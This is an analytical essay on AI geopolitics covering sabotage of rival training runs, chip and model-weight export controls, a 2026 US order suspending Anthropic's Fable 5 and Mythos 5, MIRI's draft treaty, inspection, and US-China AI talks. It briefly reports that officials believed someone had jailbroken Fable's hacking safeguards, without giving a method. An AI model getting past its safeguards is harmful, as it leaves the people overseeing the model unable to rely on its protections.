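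The safety camp has no common position on sabotage. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, leads one of the camp's best-known organisations. Yudkowsky called for air strikes on rogue data centres two years before the paper appeared, but he wanted many countries to agree first on the rule that the strikes would enforce. MIRI thinks MAIM addresses the right question but that its attacks would come too late and be too weak. Other safety advocates fear that sabotage would gain a few months but destroy the trust a treaty needs, or start the war they hope to prevent.

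### A rival begins a very large training run

Suppose satellite images and chip purchases show that a rival has started a training run ten times larger than any before it, and analysts flag it as a possible bid for dominance. On the invented figures above, there is a 32 percent chance that it is one.

Let *r* be the chance that the run ends in disaster for the watching state if nobody interferes. An attack prevents the disaster with probability *s* and starts a war with probability *w*. If the state considers the war and the disaster equally bad, it gains from attacking when *r* × *s* > *w*, or *r* > *w*/*s*. The values of *s* and *w* below are also invented.

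| Kind of attack | *s* | *w* | Attack if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 30% | 2% | 7% |
| Covert cyberattack on a hardened project | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Missile strike | 80% | 50% | 63% |

**An accelerationist government** that agrees with Sacks about how quickly rivals catch up might think a real bid has only a 10 percent chance of producing lasting dominance. It also dismisses loss of control. Its *r* is about 3 percent, too low to justify even a cyberattack. It orders a larger run of its own and perhaps tries to steal the rival's weights, so the rival soon sees a suspicious run too and has to make the same decision. An accelerationist who believes the winner takes everything would reason like the hawk below.

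**A hawkish government** puts the chance that a real bid would lead to domination at 90 percent. Its *r* is 29 percent, high enough to justify a covert cyberattack but not a missile strike. The attack ruins some weeks of training, but the rival restores an earlier copy of the model and hardens its systems, so another cyberattack is no longer worthwhile. The government must then accept the training run or consider a strike.

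A small change in belief could change the hawk's decision. If it thought subjugation twice as bad as the war, a missile strike would be worthwhile once *r* passed 31 percent, and one more alarming report from a spy could be enough to push it past that point. A suspicious government would also see the rival's hardening of its systems as further proof of a bid for dominance, even if the rival had hardened them only because somebody attacked them.

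**A safety-minded government** reaches nearly the same number for a different reason. It expects a successful bid by its rival to end badly whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it, so its *r* is close to the full 32 percent. But it fears its own laboratories for the same reason, and can offer to stop its own largest training run if the rival does the same and lets inspectors in. A rival racing mainly out of fear might accept.

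If the rival refuses inspectors, that is some evidence of a bid, though a country may also refuse them to protect military secrets. The government could then try a cyberattack to gain time. A six-month delay would be valuable if the government used it to reach a treaty or make real progress on alignment, but of little use if both countries spent it hardening their data centres. Mazarr would have the government promise never to attack, which might calm a frightened rival. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states are unlikely to accept a halt unless someone can detect cheating and stop it, so they would want the government to keep the threat of sabotage in reserve while it negotiated.

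## Nonproliferation through chips, model weights and treaties

People use the word "nonproliferation" for keeping chips for a suspicious training run out of a rival's hands, agreeing with the rival that neither side will start such a run, and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. The first two are alternatives to attacking the run. The three aims need different controls and attract different supporters.

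### Three aims under one name

Keeping AI weapons from terrorists has the widest support, including from the safety camp, the hawks and Zuckerberg. A terrorist group can't train a frontier model, so the risk depends on whether it can use, download or steal someone else's.

The hawks want to **deny a rival the means to compete**. A rival state can train its own models, so its ability to compete depends on how many advanced chips it can get. Amodei also supports this aim, and accelerationists are divided over it.

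**Mutual restraint** means that the leading countries stop or slow their own AI development. Much of the safety camp wants this, as do the few hawks who would give up an American superintelligence to prevent a Chinese one. Most accelerationists reject it.

Groups that agree on one aim can split over another. Safety advocates and hawks both support chip controls, but if China offered to freeze its largest training runs in return for chips, many safety advocates would be tempted to accept and most hawks would refuse. Hawks who want to keep AI from terrorists may also want American open-weight models to displace Chinese ones, even though terrorists could download either. Beijing might help keep AI from terrorists, but its official safety framework classifies foreign export controls as a risk.

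MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rates the danger of misuse as low both if the United States races to control AI globally and if the world agrees to halt. It rates the dangers of war and loss of control as high in the American race and low in the halt. These ratings are MIRI's judgments, but anyone who accepts them and fears only terrorists could support either future, while anyone who also fears war or loss of control has reason to prefer the halt.

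### What each control can stop

Chip controls work best against a rival state. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so these controls do little to stop a small group that already has the weights. A rival state can get round the controls by smuggling chips, renting them in another country or learning to make its own.

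Securing model weights protects against both rivals and terrorists, who could otherwise steal a trained model without paying to train it. Export law does little to prevent theft because it relies on people applying for licences. Protection has to come from guards, locked-down computers and checks on staff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an estimate that no leading company could keep out a well-funded state.

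Securing a model's weights is pointless once they are openly released. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that open release gives dangerous abilities to malicious people and makes a coordinated pause harder by increasing the number of groups able to do frontier research. Supporters of open models can reply that withholding a model achieves little if an equally good one is already free to download. This reply is strong when one American company is deciding alone whether to release a model no better than the Chinese ones. It is weaker for a model well ahead of anything available, and it would fail if the American and Chinese governments both restricted release, as Chinese officials have considered doing.

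A developer can also give its strongest model only to selected users. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos, had grown to about 200 organisations by June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). These organisations can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool, but others have to wait, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

Restricted access also hinders distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy picks up much of the original's behaviour without any theft of weights. A company can block suspicious accounts, but a determined developer can open new ones under other names. Distillation also undermines rules based on the computing power used in training, because a regulator who looks only at the copy will miss the computing power used to train the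 original.

### Chip policy from Biden to Trump

Hawks and safety advocates both got something from Biden's last major rule on AI, which the Commerce Department issued a week before he left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised the controls on chips and added one on model weights. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, or to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The weights of open models, which anyone could download, were exempt. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, foreign buyers who accepted security conditions would in return get access to the most advanced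 American models and the chips to train them.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS made the announcement, a win for the industry's allies, in a press release. Senator Warren later asked Congress's chief auditor whether the press release had the legal status of a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

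The administration then changed its mind about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for H20 sales, in July it agreed to grant licences, and in August Trump said the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. The administration was beginning to treat chip controls as something it could trade. In November BIS suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklists to any company at least half owned by a listed one, and China suspended several limits on rare earth exports in return, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get American controls lifted by offering access to its minerals.

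On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Under the new policy, officials judge each application separately instead of presuming that they will refuse it. Its conditions limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

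ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled chip sales to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is the accelerationist case for making other countries depend on American technology. It conflicts with denying China chips, because a Chinese company that depends on Nvidia can still train its models. An accelerationist can answer that denial only pushes China to make its own chips sooner, but Chinese regulators are eager to protect their chip industry, which suggests that this may happen either way.

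### The rule that took effect on the day of the summit

By 2026 the largest gap in US chip export controls was that Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned abroad, for example in Malaysia. BIS guidance of 31 May confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country (Crowell & Moring, 2026), but this did not cover rentals.

On 16 November BIS released a rule to restrict remote access to US AI chips abroad, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*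 (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. If a data centre can't or won't identify its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knows it exceeds the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with some exceptions.

By a rough calculation, the limit allows the training of small models but not frontier models. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about a month to complete 10^24 operations, roughly the scale of a modest language model, and more than eight years to complete 10^26. The limit applies to each data centre unless several work as one, so a company could still spread many small jobs across different countries.

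The rule came out of a dispute inside the administration. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had complained that the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick was slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China, and said he understood both sides. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of how divided the agencies were.

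Hawks had regained ground, but the rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to say that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a law to cover it. The House passed a bill, but it never became law.

In January, American officials agreed to consider selling H200s to Chinese companies, and in November they restricted renting out the same chips abroad. This combination makes sense if Washington wants to choose the customers and collect a fee, but it is hard to justify as a way to deny China the chips. Safety advocates also lost the control on model weights, which officials had never enforced, when the November rule formally repealed Biden's diffusion rule. Xi and Trump left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

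### The order against Fable and Mythos

The government had applied export controls to a model itself five months earlier. In the week of 8 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against hacking. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both off for every customer to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

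Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days before the order, the company had asked for the government to have the power to block unacceptable models. After the order, it complained that the decision was neither fair nor based on facts. A company can consistently want the government to have this power and object to how officials use it, but officials can easily misuse the power if they don't have to publish their evidence.

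The order also confused two aims, preventing criminal misuse and denying the model to a rival state. Nationality is irrelevant to the first, because an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as a foreign one could. It matters to the second, but the order was far too broad for that purpose, since it covered British banks and Canadian engineers living in California.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to a letter seen by Ghaffary and Eastland (*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol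 model only to partners whom the administration had approved. Trump had signed an order ruling out mandatory licences for AI models ten days before the order against Anthropic, yet for a few weeks the two leading companies were under something close to a licensing system.

### An off switch and a draft treaty

None of these measures restrains the United States. MIRI has the most detailed proposal for restraining every country at once. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes a "Halt", a worldwide stop to frontier AI, from an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and equipment that would make a halt possible. It argues that people who disagree about whether to halt should still support building the Off Switch.

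Building the switch is more controversial than MIRI hopes. It would require tracking chips and admitting inspectors, which exposes secrets even if nobody ever uses the switch. A country that is behind may also suspect that the leading country will want to use the switch while still ahead.

Six months later MIRI published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules:

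| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research towards superintelligence, or that would make cheating easier | Prohibited |
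| Using existing models, and narrow applications such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

The limit on training is strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, enough to require inspectors, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department could easily own that many.

The number is so low because of how soon an unmonitored cluster could break the rules. At the same speed as before, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years of such progress, the 16 chips could match today's 10^24-operation model in under two months. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. The research restrictions are the hardest part to accept, because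 governments would have to tell scientists which ideas they may not pursue. Scher and colleagues admit that such a ban is normally a bad idea.

A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Each country would also run its own checks, since neither would trust the other or a neutral agency. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspectors.

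New chips are easier to count than existing ones, because inspectors can follow them from the few factories that make them. To count existing chips, governments would combine compulsory reporting, sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to a state that refused the treaty, then apply sanctions and visa bans. If the state still worked towards superintelligence, members could disrupt the work. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks proposes, except that many states would have accepted the rule beforehand. Disruption might work against a small country, but against China or the United States it could lead to war between the treaty's two guarantors.

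Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up the United States' lead and useful AI, leaking secrets, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also say that no government now has the will to sign it. They therefore suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could already check some of this. A frontier data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city, and inspectors can use serial numbers to check whether declared chips are where their owners say they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a system in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier and states report where every one is. The system would aim to ensure that "not many" chips are missing or altered, since a perfect count is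 impossible.

Sampling makes declared chips easy to check. If a country has altered 1 percent of them, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But a sample of declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent. The missing 100,000, working together at the speed assumed earlier, could complete 10^26 operations in just over three weeks. Scher and colleagues make the general point that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

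Inspectors can't yet tell remotely what a chip is doing. Even training can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it now consists of running a model on problems and rewarding its successes.

Stolen or copied weights are even harder to monitor, because they fit on a few hard drives and copying them leaves the originals in place. Research is also hard to monitor. Scher and colleagues hope that interviews and whistleblowers will be enough, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That may work in countries where whistleblowers can safely speak to foreign inspectors.

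Governments could therefore verify only a modest agreement now. They could declare their largest data centres, announce very large training runs and let inspectors confirm where the chips are, but they could not yet verify a ban on superintelligence research. Even a modest agreement becomes harder to verify each year as more chips spread to more places. Chip controls help by leaving fewer countries to inspect, but if they drive China to build a separate chip industry, inspectors could no longer track every chip from the same few factories.

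### The Baruch Plan

The United States has offered to give up its lead in a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onward. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would destroy them once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

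The dispute over the Baruch Plan was largely about who should go first, and the same dispute would arise over any AI treaty. Amodei wants to negotiate with authoritarian governments while keeping chips from China, which to Beijing looks much like Baruch's offer to disarm later. But unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, China already has models close to the best, so it could give up something real in return. The United States also has a smaller lead to lose than it had then. MIRI's council would avoid the fight over the veto by putting both powers in charge, but nobody could then punish either of them.

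### The bargain that non-nuclear states accepted

The less ambitious Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. In return, the others would get help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the five agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many of the others also had less need for their own weapons because an ally's already protected them.

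Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only four countries beyond the five nuclear states it recognises have the bomb today. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's inspectors had trouble detecting undeclared sites. In the 1980s they visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq worked on a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the Gulf War.

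A country without a frontier laboratory would want something in return for agreeing never to build one. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and Biden's diffusion rule offered chips and models to buyers who accepted security conditions. Access to chips is harder to offer safely than reactor fuel was, because the chips that run a hospital's software can also train a dangerous model. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference.

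Suppliers could keep the chips in monitored data centres and offer customers only access to them. Customers would then depend on the supplier's goodwill, and the June order showed how quickly Washington can cut foreigners off. India already worries about this dependence. Its government would have more reason to trust jointly controlled data centres on Indian soil, because no single power could switch them off. However, inspectors would have to be sure that India could not seize them.

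Help with defence would be safer to share. If a restricted model finds a flaw in software that banks worldwide use, its developer can send them the fix without sending the model. Countries that agreed not to train or release dangerous models could get such fixes early, along with vaccines and other protections developed with AI. This would fit the aim of keeping AI weapons from terrorists, and the United States and China could both offer it without first settling their rivalry.

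An AI nonproliferation treaty would not replace restraint by the leading countries. Non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the five nuclear powers recognized by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty have not disarmed, yet most have stayed in the treaty, partly because a bomb would gain them little. Frontier AI may be worth much more to an economy, and if the leading countries kept improving theirs, the others would give up more each year they went without it. A treaty that restrained only the followers would therefore have to offer them far more than the 1968 treaty offered non-nuclear states.

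## Whether a divided country can make and keep an agreement

An AI treaty with China would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, where the camps disagree about whether there should be one. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with legislators, officials, companies and voters at home. He called the deals that could win approval at home a country's "win-set", and two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

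### How division narrows the range

Suppose negotiators can set the strictness of inspections from 0 (no inspections) to 10 (permanent inspectors in every large data centre). All the numbers here are invented. Forty senators fear losing control of AI and will accept levels 5 to 10. Thirty hawks will accept 4 to 8, because weaker inspections would let China cheat and stronger ones would expose American secrets. Thirty accelerationists will accept nothing above 3. China will accept 2 to 6.

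A treaty needs 67 votes, so it can pass only if the safety-minded senators and the hawks vote for it together. Together they have 70 votes and accept levels 5 to 8, but China's limits narrow that range to 5 to 6. If four hawks change their minds, no treaty can pass at any level.

A president can bypass the Senate with an executive agreement, which needs only a signature, but the terms must still be ones the president accepts. An accelerationist president could agree with China on levels 2 to 3, which 70 of these senators would consider too weak.

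Division can also help a negotiator. The American in this example can truthfully say that the Senate will reject anything below 5, so China has to accept 5 even if it would prefer 2. This idea, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, works only if the other side believes that a concession will be enough. If Beijing thinks the Senate will reject everything, or that the next president will cancel whatever it approves, Beijing has no reason to concede anything.

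### Why hawks pay less

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), a study of arms control, examines the saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China.

In the model, the president knows whether the rival will keep a treaty, but most senators do not. Suppose senators think there is a 50 percent chance that it will. A moderately hawkish president dislikes cutting weapons and signs only if he knows the rival will comply, so senators can infer from his signature that the treaty is safe. A strongly dovish president wants to cut weapons anyway and might sign in either case, so his signature leaves their estimate at 50 percent.

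A dovish president can still win approval for a treaty if a hawkish senator who knows the subject endorses it. The senator will want concessions in return, usually more spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions the ratification premium. The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows what the president gave for it, because the senator would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty. Kreps and colleagues argue that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Nixon in 1968, could have gone to China too, but would have had to concede more at home.

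Only moderate hawks have this advantage. In the same model, a president who is too hawkish signs no agreement because he won't make even the smallest cut the other side requires.

Kreps and colleagues test the theory on two pairs of nuclear agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. Nixon promised the military a new submarine and bomber to win support for SALT I, but his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had intended to build them anyway. Barack Obama had to promise a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal to get New START through, whereas George W. Bush's similar Moscow Treaty passed without opposition. The table adds two other treaties from their list.

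| Treaty | President who signed | Senate vote | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (part of SALT I), 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None; Carter withdrew it | – |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 | 91% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | 94–0 | 100% |
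| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | 32% |

The figures also have a simpler explanation. Democrats voted heavily for all these treaties, whoever signed them, so a Republican president could count on the other party's votes from the start. That would produce the same pattern even if no senator learned anything from his signature. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisanship are hard to tell apart. They also find no significant difference in how often the two parties' presidents get treaties ratified. Their cases are good evidence that Democratic presidents make more concessions to win ratification, but weaker evidence about why.

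### Four agreements

**SALT II** shows how the concessions needed to ratify a treaty can grow beyond what a president can offer. Jimmy Carter had cancelled a bomber and promised to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, so hawks doubted his judgment. Senator Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Carter then turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, against Carter's 3 percent, and on 12 December 1979 Carter announced about 4 percent. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite a historian of the treaty who thinks it would have passed if the Senate had voted in August.

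The **INF Treaty** abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range and let each side inspect the other's sites. Ronald Reagan's reputation as a hawk helped him at home, but he also needed a willing partner. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) builds on Putnam to argue that a leader must be both able to win support for a deal at home and willing to make one abroad. Elected hawks are good at winning support because the public trusts them not to give too much away. Unelected leaders depend less on public trust, so a dove like Mikhail Gorbachev can act on his wish to cooperate. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Both cases ended in agreement, so they don't show how often such pairs fail to reach one.

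Bill Clinton never found a senator to play Nunn's role for the test-ban treaty. Critics doubted that monitors could detect very small nuclear tests, and only a handful of Republicans voted for it. The Senate's rejection in October 1999 was widely considered the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency, according to Bower (2008). Yet a country can keep a limit that it refuses to ratify, as long as the limit suits it. The United States had stopped testing in 1992 and carried out no nuclear explosions for more than two decades after the vote.

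Obama avoided this problem with the Iran deal of 2015 by not submitting it as a treaty. A majority of senators opposed it, but they lacked the 60 votes to end debate on a motion of disapproval. In May 2018 Trump withdrew on his own authority, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Kreps and colleagues predict choices like Obama's, because the premium rises as the parties move further apart, giving Democratic presidents more reason to use executive agreements.

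Concessions to win hawks' support would be harder to make for an AI treaty than for SALT II. Carter could spend more on forces that SALT II didn't limit, and Moscow didn't object to the increase. A president seeking hawks' support for a limit on frontier training might offer them more military computing power or tighter chip controls. But the military's chips could also be used for the training that the treaty forbids, and China already treats the controls as a threat. Protection for power stations and hospitals would be a safer offer, though hawks might not think it enough.

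### The September agreement

The 2026 talks are far from a treaty. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start an AI dialogue, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the next talks as the first under Trump. By then, more than two years had passed since the Geneva meeting.

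Trump and Xi announced a new dialogue after Xi's state visit to Washington. The table compares the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders supposedly agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
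| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |

The two accounts differ only in the name. This difference is harmless, and it is an example of the two-level game because Trump could tell Americans that China had adopted his term while Chinese readers saw the usual one.

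More seriously, neither account defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it isn't clear what each side would tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow was more specific, requiring each to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war.

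Even a good definition would not be enough, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident it hasn't heard of. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for a government breaking a promise because it can't carry it out at home. American AI developers often disclose incidents late, and no federal law requires them to report every serious one. The channel therefore depends on the outcome of the dispute over reporting rules in Congress and the states. China's government has more power over its companies, but local officials and managers may also hide bad news from it.

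### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would go beyond September's agreement.

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen nine days later. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. His two descriptions of the agreement are inconsistent, because a rule for every military decision would cover a drone that chooses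 a single target, but a rule for major actions might not.

No written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The leaders did sign a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day on strategic stability and energy, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* ("Trump says Putin refused the invitation", 2026), from the Romanian site Realitatea. A better precedent is from November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement.

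Xi's own words were more general. He told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). EdexLive's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping place superintelligence and human control over AI* reports that he had said much the same in Washington in September, without naming any rules.

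Reports also differ over what else the presidents agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) is a weak source for a diplomatic agreement, but Trump used a similar phrase. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times, says he spoke of "joint guardrails" at the White House and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The newspaper asked the White House for details but had received none by publication.

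These statements are compatible with Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in a speech at the Shenzhen summit if he objects to international bodies but not to a private understanding with Xi. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had made that distinction in September, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But Interfax-Ukraine reports that Trump also used the speech to oppose anything that might control or restrain the technology, which would rule out a limit on training even if only two countries signed it.

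### How far the steps reach

The table ranks possible commitments by how much they require of each side. The objections in the last column are inferred from what the camps want on other issues.

| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 | Likely objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Both governments have announced it | Few, if it stays bilateral |
| Warning each other of incidents | Both have announced a channel but not defined an incident | Accelerationists, if companies must report |
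| Sharing ways to test models | Bessent said he expected it | Hawks, who fear teaching a rival |
| Promising limits | Bessent describes a spoken promise on military decisions | Hawks and the armed forces, if it becomes precise |
| Limits that each side can verify | None | Accelerationists, and hawks who refuse inspectors |

The military promise is more ambitious than the incident channel but much harder to check. An inspector examining a drone can't tell whether an officer will approve its targets in a war. Even if one does, the officer may approve whatever the machine suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions people must make. He says China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September Pete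 Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

Congress could make the American half of the promise firmer without waiting for China. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the use of military AI. Neither has passed. A law would give American officers a rule to follow and let Congress ask whether they were following it, though it would not let China verify anything.

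Shared testing is the next practical step, but the accounts of Shenzhen from VOA, The Epoch Times and Reuters don't mention any exchange of tests. Hawks reasonably object to sharing some tests, because a test of whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a power grid may show a rival which abilities to look for. Officials could start with tests of whether a model obeys an order to shut down. These reveal much less, and each country would gain if the other's developers used them. The safety camp would probably support this but complain that it restrains nobody, since a company can run a good test and release the model whatever the result.

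### Could Trump carry a deal?

Goldfien's two conditions are useful here, because Trump might be able to get a treaty approved but unwilling to negotiate one.

Trump has considerable advantages at home in winning support for a treaty. Accelerationists who would dismiss a Democrat's treaty as the work of doomers would find it harder to dismiss his that way. If all 56 Democratic senators supported a treaty, he would need only 11 Republicans, and nearly all Republican senators voted for Reagan's INF Treaty. Democrats might oppose a treaty to deny Trump a victory, but many of them want limits on AI more than he does.

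However, the theory of the ratification premium does not fit Trump perfectly. Senators would want to know whether a treaty would damage American industry and whether China would cheat. Trump's signature would reassure them about industry, but less about China, because he also wants trade deals from Xi and has sold China chips that hawks wanted to withhold. Since he might sign to increase soybean exports, his signature, like Carter's, wouldn't prove that the treaty was safe. He might therefore still need a respected China hawk in the Senate to endorse it, and that senator could ask for a lot in return.

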